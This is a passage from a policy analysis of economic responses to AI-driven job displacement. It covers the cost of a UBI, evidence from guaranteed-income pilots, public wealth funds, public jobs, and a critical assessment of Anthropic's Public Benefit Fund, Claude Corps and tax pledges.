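Economists call this a negative income tax. With a $2,000 floor and a 50% withdrawal rate, payments end at earnings of $4,000 a month. If the government instead paid everyone a UBI of $2,000 and added a 50% tax on the first $4,000 of monthly earnings, each person would end up with the same income. The main difference is that the government can pay a UBI without checking incomes first, while a negative income tax requires up-to-date income information, which the government doesn't have for many freelancers.

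### What a universal basic income would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to about 267 million US adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. That is roughly 61% of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, which was about $5.2 trillion. The government was already running a deficit of about $1.8 trillion. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, economic growth would bring in about $1.4 trillion more a year at today's tax rates, less than half the program's cost.

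The $3.2 trillion overstates the burden, since many people would pay back in tax what they received. A consumption tax with no exemptions would need a rate of about 16% to fund the whole program. A single adult who spent $75,000 a year would pay $12,000 in tax and receive $12,000, and a couple would break even at $150,000. People who spent less would gain. The net transfer between people would be well below $3.2 trillion, though the government would still need the power to raise the full amount.

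For a displaced worker, $12,000 a year is not much, since it is below the federal poverty guideline for one person (about $16,000) and less than a fifth of median full-time pay. Rajan (2026) reports in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* that Elon Musk has called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" through federal checks. If that meant the median wage of $62,400 for every adult, it would cost $16.7 trillion, more than half of a $30 trillion economy. That would be possible only after far more growth than in any of Anthropic's scenarios.

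A fixed payment would also shrink relative to output in a fast-growing economy. If output grew 5% a year, a $1,000 payment would be less than two-fifths as large relative to output after 20 years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a UBI to total output or the capital stock. Tying it to output would give recipients a constant share of growth, but payments would fall in a recession unless the law set a minimum.

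Whether a UBI would help the poorest people depends on what it replaces. Nancy Folbre, an economist interviewed in *Backing for UBI Is Growing* (Polychroniou, 2026), wants an income floor on top of existing social programs. Some other versions would replace those programs. The average unemployment insurance claimant receives about $2,060 a month, so someone who got a UBI of $1,000 a month instead would lose more than half of that while out of work.

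### What happened when people received regular cash

Over the past decade, more than 250 guaranteed income pilots have run in 40 US states and the District of Columbia, according to the Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). One of the largest was the OpenResearch trial, which Sam Altman helped fund. From 2020 to 2023, 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50. Researchers randomly assigned people to the groups.

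In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) found that labor force participation was 2 percentage points lower among the recipients than in the comparison group. Recipients also worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week, or about eight or nine days a year. Leaving out the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, or about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar they received. They spent most of the time this freed on leisure, and their jobs were no better. In a companion study, stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

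A German trial, Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen, found no such drop in work. From 2021 to 2024, 107 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month, and they kept working about 40 hours a week, as did the comparison group. But a sample that small could easily miss an effect as modest as the one in Texas and Illinois.

Alaska has the longest-running program. Its Permanent Fund invests some of the state's oil revenue and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, recently between about $1,000 and $3,300. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people worked less, while everyone's extra spending created jobs for others. A trial that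 pays a few scattered people can't detect jobs created this way. The dividend is also far too small to live on, so few people could have stopped working because of it.

In the longest trial of a monthly payment, the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 44 villages in rural Kenya about $22.50 a month in 2018 and plans to continue for 12 years. After roughly two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) found that people had moved from wage work into self-employment but worked no less in total. The promise of long-term income seems to have helped them start businesses. That is encouraging for poor farming villages with little access to credit, but it may not apply to an American accountant whose profession has shrunk.

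None of these studies tests a world with few jobs. Most recipients in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month on top of a wage, whereas a displaced worker in Tier 3 might have no other income. The trials measured whether people chose to work less when work was available. If employers no longer needed them, that choice would matter much less, and whether they could live on the payment for decades would matter more. The programs were also funded by donations or oil revenue, plus some research funding in the German one, so none of them shows how people would respond to the taxes that a national UBI requires.

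*Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium* (2026) summarizes an earlier model by Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández in which a UBI lowers welfare overall. Future generations lose most because the higher taxes lead people to invest less in education and skills, and this loss outweighs the protection for adults displaced by automation. The same paper cites Maitreesh Ghatak and François Maniquet, who think a UBI might make sense in developing countries with poor welfare institutions, or as a short-term addition to other benefits. Anthropic would use it in nearly the opposite case, as a lasting measure in a rich country. The result about skills is a strong reason not to introduce a large UBI now, but the loss would shrink if AI made those skills much less valuable.

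### Who would own the AI wealth

UBI leaves the ownership of AI companies unchanged and taxes their owners. Anthropic's other candidate policies would instead give the public or workers some of the capital. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, argue that debates about these plans mostly concern how much control citizens should have over the capital.

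| | Who owns the assets | Who is paid | When money starts to flow | If AI company values fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | Private investors, as now | Every adult | Within weeks or months of a law | Payments can continue, but tax revenue falls |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government | Everyone, through dividends or public services | Soon if companies donate shares, but in small amounts | The fund shrinks, and payments follow |
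| Worker ownership shares | Employees of AI enterprises | Those employees | When the company pays dividends or they can sell | Workers may lose savings and jobs together |
| Much larger capital accounts | Individuals | Each account holder | When the rules allow withdrawals | Each holder bears the loss |

A public fund's main weakness is the amount of capital it needs. If it pays out 5% of its value each year, every $1 trillion yields $50 billion, or about $187 per adult. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would take $64 trillion, more than twice a year's US output. Individual accounts would need the same total, $240,000 per adult, if people lived on the same 5% return.

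Norway has built a fund on this scale per person. Its oil fund holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or roughly $350,000 each. Norway made its first deposit in 1996 and had unusually large oil income for its small population. Under its rule of spending about 3% a year, the fund could pay each person about $10,500 a year, though Norway spends the money on public services instead. Starting a US fund early would be useful, but the fund could not support many displaced workers within a few years.

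A fund can spread a loss over time more easily than a person can. Alaska limits withdrawals from its fund to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. If a fund with this rule lost half its value and didn't recover, payments would fall by about 10% in the first year that counted the loss and be down by half after five years. Someone who had to sell shares from an individual account to pay rent right after a crash would take the whole loss at once.

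Trammell and Ho explain why citizens might want ownership rather than a monthly check. Workers can strike because employers need them, and that bargaining power may have helped sustain democracy and the welfare state. If robots did nearly all the work, people on UBI would have to rely on politicians to keep taxing the robots' owners. But Trammell and Ho also see reason for less pessimism, because rich countries already make large, lasting payments to elderly and disabled people whose labor has little market value.

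Government ownership doesn't remove the political risk either. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, cutting each person's payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Individual accounts are better protected from a single budget decision, but people may sell their shares or invest badly. A rule against selling would reduce that risk but also prevent displaced workers from using the money when they needed it.

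Trammell and Ho add that a government could pay cash and let people buy shares themselves. They see three possible reasons to provide capital directly: people may save too little, concentrated ownership may give the wealthy dangerous political power, and one large fund may be able to invest more cheaply and coordinate its votes as a shareholder. The concern about political power is the most specific to AI, and a generous UBI would not address it because it applies even if nobody is poor.

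Worker shares are the least suitable of the four for replacing lost income, because they pay people who have jobs. A company with ten employees and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue would share its profits with only ten people. The plan might still help employees keep a larger share of the gains. Under a related policy, France requires larger firms to share part of their excess profits with staff. Elio Nimier-David and colleagues (2023) studied what happened when France extended this rule to firms with 50 to 100 employees in 1990. The labor share at these firms rose by 1.8 percentage points, with no detectable effect on investment or productivity, and low-skilled workers gained most. This is good evidence for profit sharing in ordinary firms.

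### Rival plans for sharing the gains

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund on April 6, 2026, two months before Anthropic published its framework. The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in growth from AI, and would invest in both AI companies and other firms that use the technology, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. This mix would protect the fund if today's AI developers lost out to competitors. OpenAI left open how policymakers and AI companies would provide the initial capital. Altman described OpenAI's paper as a starting point rather than a prescription, To Vima reports.

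OpenAI has an interest in a plan that leaves most of its ownership unchanged, though The Decoder notes that the company acknowledged the gains might concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". Altman has also moved away from UBI. Rajan quotes him as preferring a share in what AI creates, because the share's value could grow over time.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, with its 50% stock transfer, would take far more. The technology site oracore.dev put a possible OpenAI donation at 1% to 5%. For a company worth $1 trillion, the difference is as follows:

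| Share transferred to the fund | Value | Yearly payment per adult at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | about $2 |
| 5% | $50 billion | about $9 |
| 50% | $500 billion | about $94 |

Even under Sanders's plan, the dividend could replace wages only if there were many trillion-dollar companies or if the companies' value grew enormously. The plan might have a larger effect on who controls the companies, since a government with half the voting shares could influence how they use AI and whether they replace workers. But the government would then profit from the companies it regulates, and it might hesitate to block an unsafe model if doing so would reduce everyone's dividend.

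President Trump has given less detail about companies "giving back". He told reporters in June that the public would "become very rich", Huamani reported. Fortune put Anthropic's value at $965 billion that month. If Anthropic gave away the entire company, each US adult would receive a one-time sum of about $3,600. Voluntary gifts are likely to be much smaller, such as SpaceX's gift of shares for children's accounts, worth about $255 per child in November. Companies can also stop giving when profits fall.

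In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Google DeepMind researchers Jacobs and Imas (2026) compared eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility, and how well they would work in different economic scenarios. Anthropic's tiers mainly match measures to the severity of unemployment. Testing measures across scenarios is a useful addition because a government may not know at first whether job losses are temporary.

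A separate DeepMind paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assessed 24 measures with an automated system of several AI agents. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, along with targeted industrial policy. The choice of a negative income tax is sensible because it would pay out little while most people had good jobs and would expand automatically as earnings fell, though the system's ratings are not evidence of how people would behave. Anthropic doesn't list a negative income tax as a candidate, but a common income floor that was withdrawn gradually as earnings rose would work in much the same way.

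All these plans need political support. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 policies, including a sovereign wealth fund, and warned that public support would be hard to win for some of those large enough to address the problem. In a crisis, expanding a modest existing benefit may be easier than introducing a universal payment, which is a practical argument for Anthropic's approach of starting with basic needs relief and moving to a common floor.

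### Public jobs in care, teaching and community work

Anthropic proposes spending part of any AI surplus on jobs that involve working with people and communities, in addition to paying people who have no work. These jobs may be harder for AI to take over, and the framework cites government reports of shortages of teachers and health workers. The spending would improve services and keep paid jobs available for people who want them.

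The number of useful jobs is limited, though. The US has about 3 million public school teachers and about 4 million home health and personal care aides. Increasing both groups by half would create about 3.5 million jobs. If unemployment rose from 4% to 25%, about 36 million more people would be out of work, roughly ten times that number. A broader program could employ more people. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the main US jobs program of the 1930s, employed about 3.3 million people at its peak in 1938. The same share of today's labor force would be about 10 million, but many of the WPA's jobs were in construction, which needs less training than nursing or teaching.

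At the median full-time wage, 3.5 million public jobs would cost about $218 billion a year. Paying the same people a $24,000 floor instead would cost $84 billion, so the care and teaching would cost about $134 billion extra. That could be good value if patients and pupils benefited. Home health and personal care aides earn only about $35,000 a year, which helps explain the shortage, so some of the money should go toward better pay for existing staff.

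Gulf states have employed their citizens on a much larger scale. In 2001 the public sector employed over 60% of the national labor force in most of them and 90% in the United Arab Emirates, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers. These well-paid jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but they can also make people unwilling to accept lower private-sector pay and leave them dependent on the state. A US program could reduce these problems by paying ordinary market wages and creating jobs only where someone needs the service.

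### Whether work has value beyond pay

Anthropic admits that keeping jobs available for their own sake rests on a value judgment that not everyone shares, and says its case for public investment doesn't depend on that judgment. But the choice between public jobs and cash depends on it at least partly, because if people need work only for the income, a large enough UBI could completely replace a job.

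The most direct evidence that a payment can't replace everything a job provides comes from an experiment by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 745 people to paid work, to weekly cash of the same value without work, or to a comparison group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than the cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. Refugees in the camps had few other ways to spend their days, so the benefit might be smaller elsewhere.

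Studies in richer countries also suggest that work gives people more than income. Chan and colleagues report that losing a job lowers life satisfaction and mental health by more than the lost income can explain, and that the harm grows with time. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins. In a recent US poll, 67% of respondents said people need jobs for purpose and dignity.

Retirees who chose to stop working, however, are usually content. Unemployed people can even become happier when they reach retirement age, although their income and daily routine haven't changed. Part of the harm of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what society expects. That expectation might weaken if most people stopped working, but it would probably persist as long as some people had lost their jobs to AI and their neighbors still had theirs.

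Political positions on universal basic income (UBI) are more definite than the evidence. AEI opposes it in *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched RAISE US as an alternative to basic income, with former House Speaker Paul Ryan on its advisory board. *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That* (Santens, 2026) criticizes a related plan, promoted by Ryan, for controlling what recipients can buy and setting requirements for their behavior. Santens, who campaigns for UBI, objects that such rules take away people's freedom to choose.

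Chan and colleagues give both sides some support. They call purely material help such as UBI valuable but "highly insufficient", and suggest volunteering, civic roles and public jobs as other sources of purpose. But they find that people do much better when they choose whether to work. That favors offering public jobs without requiring people to take one to receive the income floor, especially when there aren't enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

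## Judging what Anthropic has committed itself to

Taxpayers would pay for most of the programs in the framework, but Anthropic has also promised its own money and shares. The table shows how firm each promise was in late November 2026, just after the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

| Promise | Size | What has happened | What Anthropic can still decide |
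|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Anthropic has invited proposals but listed no awards | Which projects to fund, and when |
| Claude Corps | $150 million | The first 100 of 1,000 fellows were due to start in October | Whether to continue after the first year |
| Public Benefit Fund | 5% of shares, worth about $74 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares into a company it owns | Who gets the money, how much and when |
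| Additions to the Public Benefit Fund | Up to 2% of shares at a time | The share price has not reached the first milestone | Whether to add anything at all |
| Founders' gifts | 80% of the seven founders' shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price | Recipients and timing are undecided | The founders can withdraw their pledges |
| Taxes | "Our fair share" | Anthropic has named no tax or rate | Which taxes to support, if any |

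### The research fund

The Economic Futures Research Fund will pay outside researchers to test policies like those in the framework. Its five priorities are how firms introduce AI at work, help for people changing jobs, income support, ways for workers to own part of AI-driven growth, and public investment. Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits can apply, but individuals can't. Anthropic won't directly fund anything below $1 million because it found the many small grants in an earlier program hard to manage.

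Most grants are $5 million to $30 million, so the fund could pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. The most useful experiments might use up the money quickly. Anthropic is interested in long trials of an unconditional income that people could live on, which are missing from the existing evidence on UBI. Paying 1,000 people $2,000 a month for five years would cost $120 million, or 60% of the fund, before any research costs.

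In late November, the fund's web page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed the priorities but no awards. Four months is a short time to choose grants of this size, but Anthropic itself warns that AI may change society faster than research usually moves, and it wants grantees to publish what they learn at key milestones.

The fund also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic wants to pay for studies that compare taxes on company profits, capital gains, computing power and automation, and a finding in favor of taxing AI use could cost it billions of dollars. An independent panel could choose those studies, and the contracts could guarantee researchers the right to publish any result. The research agenda mentions neither safeguard.

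### Claude Corps

Claude Corps will place 1,000 early-career workers in nonprofits for a year to help the staff use Claude. *Anthropic is spending $150M to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* (Constantin, 2026) reports that fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits and don't need a college degree, but can have no more than two years of full-time work experience. At least 400 host organizations will each get a $10,000 grant and free Claude credits, according to *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026). Of the $150 million, salaries come to $85 million and grants to about $4 million, which leaves around $61 million for benefits, training, administration and credits.

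Claude Corps is aimed at roughly the right group, young people starting their careers, but it has only one place for every 4,000 Americans who turn 18 each year. A laid-off 45-year-old accountant doesn't qualify. Its $150 million would pay for about 33,600 short IT courses like the one at Per Scholas. That comparison is a little unfair, because the fellows also earn a wage and do a year's work for nonprofits. Still, the program's main purpose is to spread the use of AI, and any help for displaced workers is secondary. It may also win customers for Anthropic if the nonprofits come to rely on Claude while their credits are free.

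Anthropic plans to evaluate the fellowship after its first year. If later rounds attract more qualified applicants than it can place, it could select fellows by lot and track both them and the applicants it turned away. Comparing the two groups would show whether a year of teaching people to use Claude leads to a lasting career.

### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before the IPO, Anthropic announced a much larger promise, the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make big donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. The company gives instability for workers as one example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches" than its $200 million for research, but it has not reserved any of the fund for displaced workers or for Americans.

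The announcement made the 5% contribution subject to stockholder approval. Eight days later, Anthropic filed its IPO registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), which reported that the company had already contributed 846.8 million shares. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the filing doesn't mention a vote, and the website could not confirm whether one took place.

The shares have not yet left Anthropic's control. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and under accounting rules the shares don't count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Other shareholders therefore give up nothing of substance until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so it could switch between kinds of giving. It also promises not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations, although Token Runner notes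 that the S-1 omits this promise.

Until the board approves a governance structure for the fund, it decides on every payment itself. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, four of the board's seven members are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1%. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and they now include the economist Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. According to Anthropic, its president, Daniela Amodei, said when he joined that the company had a responsibility to understand AI's economic effects and "to act on them".

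As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Those people arguably include workers who lose jobs to Claude. But this duty doesn't entitle those workers to a payment, and they have no vote on how the fund spends its money.

### How much 5% is worth

At Anthropic's June 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 5% stake was worth about $48 billion, enough for a one-time payment of roughly $140 to each US resident. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, put the stake at about $74 billion at the November 23 closing price of $87.64, which is about $217 per resident. If the fund kept its capital and paid out 5% a year, each resident would get about $11 a year.

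The money would go much further if it went only to displaced workers. A short course and 26 more weeks of benefits cost about $20,000 per person, so $74 billion could cover 3.7 million people. That is about two and a half years of displacement at the pace Goldman Sachs expects. The actual figure would be lower, because selling so many shares would probably push down the price.

The stake can also grow. Anthropic announced that the board could add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, which it had not yet disclosed, according to KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. That wording left open whether each step would be 50% of the original value or 50% above the previous step. The S-1 settled the question in favor of the second reading. It also set the baseline at the IPO price, which turned out to be $83, and based the steps on the share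 price. For a share price *P*, the number of steps is the largest whole number *n* for which

*P* ≥ $83 × 1.5ⁿ

and the fund can hold up to 5% + 2% × *n* of the company. The table ignores the small effect of issuing new shares.

| Share price | Multiple of the IPO price | Maximum stake under the S-1 | Maximum if each step were 50% of the IPO price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 7% | 9% |
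| $249 | 3 | 9% | 13% |
| $415 | 5 | 11% | 21% |
| $830 | 10 | 15% | 41% |

The compounding rule is much less generous if the company becomes extremely valuable, which is also when AI is most likely to have replaced many workers. Even so, 11% of Anthropic at five times its IPO price would be worth about $825 billion, or $2,400 per US resident.

The shares must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and their average price over the final ten days must also be above it, so a brief jump would not be enough. Even if the shares meet both conditions, the board can decide to add nothing. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading, below the first milestone, and soon fell.

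### Gifts from founders and employees

Anthropic says roughly 20% of its shares will be "dedicated to the public good". The Public Benefit Fund accounts for a quarter of that. The rest comes from the founders' pledges and a program in which Anthropic matches, at up to three to one, the shares employees pledge to charity.

The employee program is the best established of these and cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in the S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the IPO. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy. He thinks AI's new donors may act with more urgency than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the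 safe".

Little of this money may reach displaced workers, because the charities preparing for it work on causes such as global poverty and animal welfare, where it may well do more good per dollar. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that at least one founder would donate to Trump Accounts in the coming weeks, Pollard reports. Such a gift would directly support part of the framework.

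### A fair share of an unnamed tax

Anthropic writes in the framework that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but it doesn't specify a tax or a rate. It could therefore oppose every AI tax now before Congress as unfair without breaking this commitment.

Naming even a low tax rate would mean much more than the pledges to the research fund and Claude Corps. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, so the two pledges together cost less than two days' revenue. At the same pace, a 1% tax on revenue would cost Anthropic about $680 million every year, nearly twice the two pledges combined.

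A tax on profits could soon affect Anthropic too. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Cash flow is not taxable profit, but Anthropic can no longer assume that a higher corporate tax would fall only on its suppliers.

### Criticisms of Anthropic as the author

The objection that taxpayers would pay most of the cost is correct. Replacing the lost income of cognitive workers in Anthropic's extreme scenario would cost about $2.7 trillion a year, and the whole Public Benefit Fund would cover about ten days of that. But no single company could pay for such a program, and relying on donations would let less generous rivals contribute nothing. A tax on all AI companies, or on everyone who gains from AI, would be fairer and raise more. Anthropic's position on taxes therefore matters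 more than the size of its donations.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, objects to letting AI companies decide what they owe. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa. She wants stricter regulation and wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Daniela Amodei answers that nobody can understand the disruption without studying it and talking about it. The two sides partly agree, since Anthropic also asks for better government statistics and a public unit to interpret them. But DeVaan's objection holds for the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic's own board decides what counts as a public benefit.

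The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic announced its confidential IPO filing at the beginning of June, published the framework on June 10, and announced the Public Benefit Fund eight days before making the S-1 public. President Trump predicted on June 10 that giving something back would make the industry "very popular", according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*. Investors still paid more than the advertised range of $70 to $78 a share, and the IPO and a private sale to suppliers raised about $119.5 billion, Anthropic (2026) reported. That may only reflect strong demand, but shareholders have little to fear from a fund with no duty to pay anything out.

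Concern for the company's image can't be the whole explanation, because some of this work is older. The founders made their pledges when they started the company, and Anthropic published its first list of economic policy ideas in October 2025.

Warnings of mass job loss can also work as advertising, since a product that could replace half of entry-level office workers must be very capable. Dario Amodei denies trying to be a "prophet of doom" and says he wants policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt. Outsiders can't check his motives, only what Anthropic publishes. In July, its own head of economics reported that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market so far. That finding is poor advertising for software that replaces workers, though it may reassure politicians considering regulation.

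Anthropic's defenders can find some good arguments in the framework. The company published it when unemployment was only 4.3%, so no crisis had forced it to respond. It also cited evidence against its own proposals for wage insurance and retention credits, though it left out the less favorable research on longer unemployment benefits.

Anthropic also lists taxes on AI use among its candidates, though it could have suggested only taxes that fall on other people. It is hard to give Anthropic much credit for this while those taxes remain in Tier 3. Korinek and Lockwood give independent economic reasons for waiting, but a company that sells tokens would also prefer to wait.

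Gizmodo, whose headline called the framework "a Concept of a Plan", asked Anthropic how much Claude had contributed to the ideas and had received no answer when it published. Knowing would help readers a little, but the strength of the proposals depends on their evidence, whoever drafted them.

### Telling commitment from publicity

In the summer, Windfall Trust suggested that sharing equity with the public at an IPO would help distinguish "credible commitment" from "cheap talk". Anthropic has set the equity aside but has not yet shared it. It has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. A credible plan would give independent trustees control of the shares, require them to pay out a minimum each year, and reserve a stated part for displaced workers. A 5% minimum would be about $3.7 billion a year at the November price. If the share price stays above $124.50 for long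 enough, the public will learn whether the board adds the full 2%.

Anthropic could support a specific tax bill, with a stated rate, that would cost it money. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Spending a similar sum to promote a tax on its own revenue or profits would be strong evidence that it meant what it wrote. It would be reasonable for Anthropic to support a tax only if every competitor pays it too. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as taking the same position on AI development, that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. But requiring competitors to pay becomes an excuse if Anthropic never works to get such a tax passed.

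The research fund will be easier to judge once it makes awards. Some grants to economists who have criticized Anthropic would be a good sign. It would also be a good sign if the company gave results that favor taxing AI as much publicity as results that don't.

Anthropic could also follow its own advice to employers without waiting for anyone else. The Hawley and Warner bill would cover the company now that its shares are publicly traded. Anthropic could already publish the figures on layoffs and unfilled vacancies for its staff of about 5,300, along with how many people it hires into their first job.
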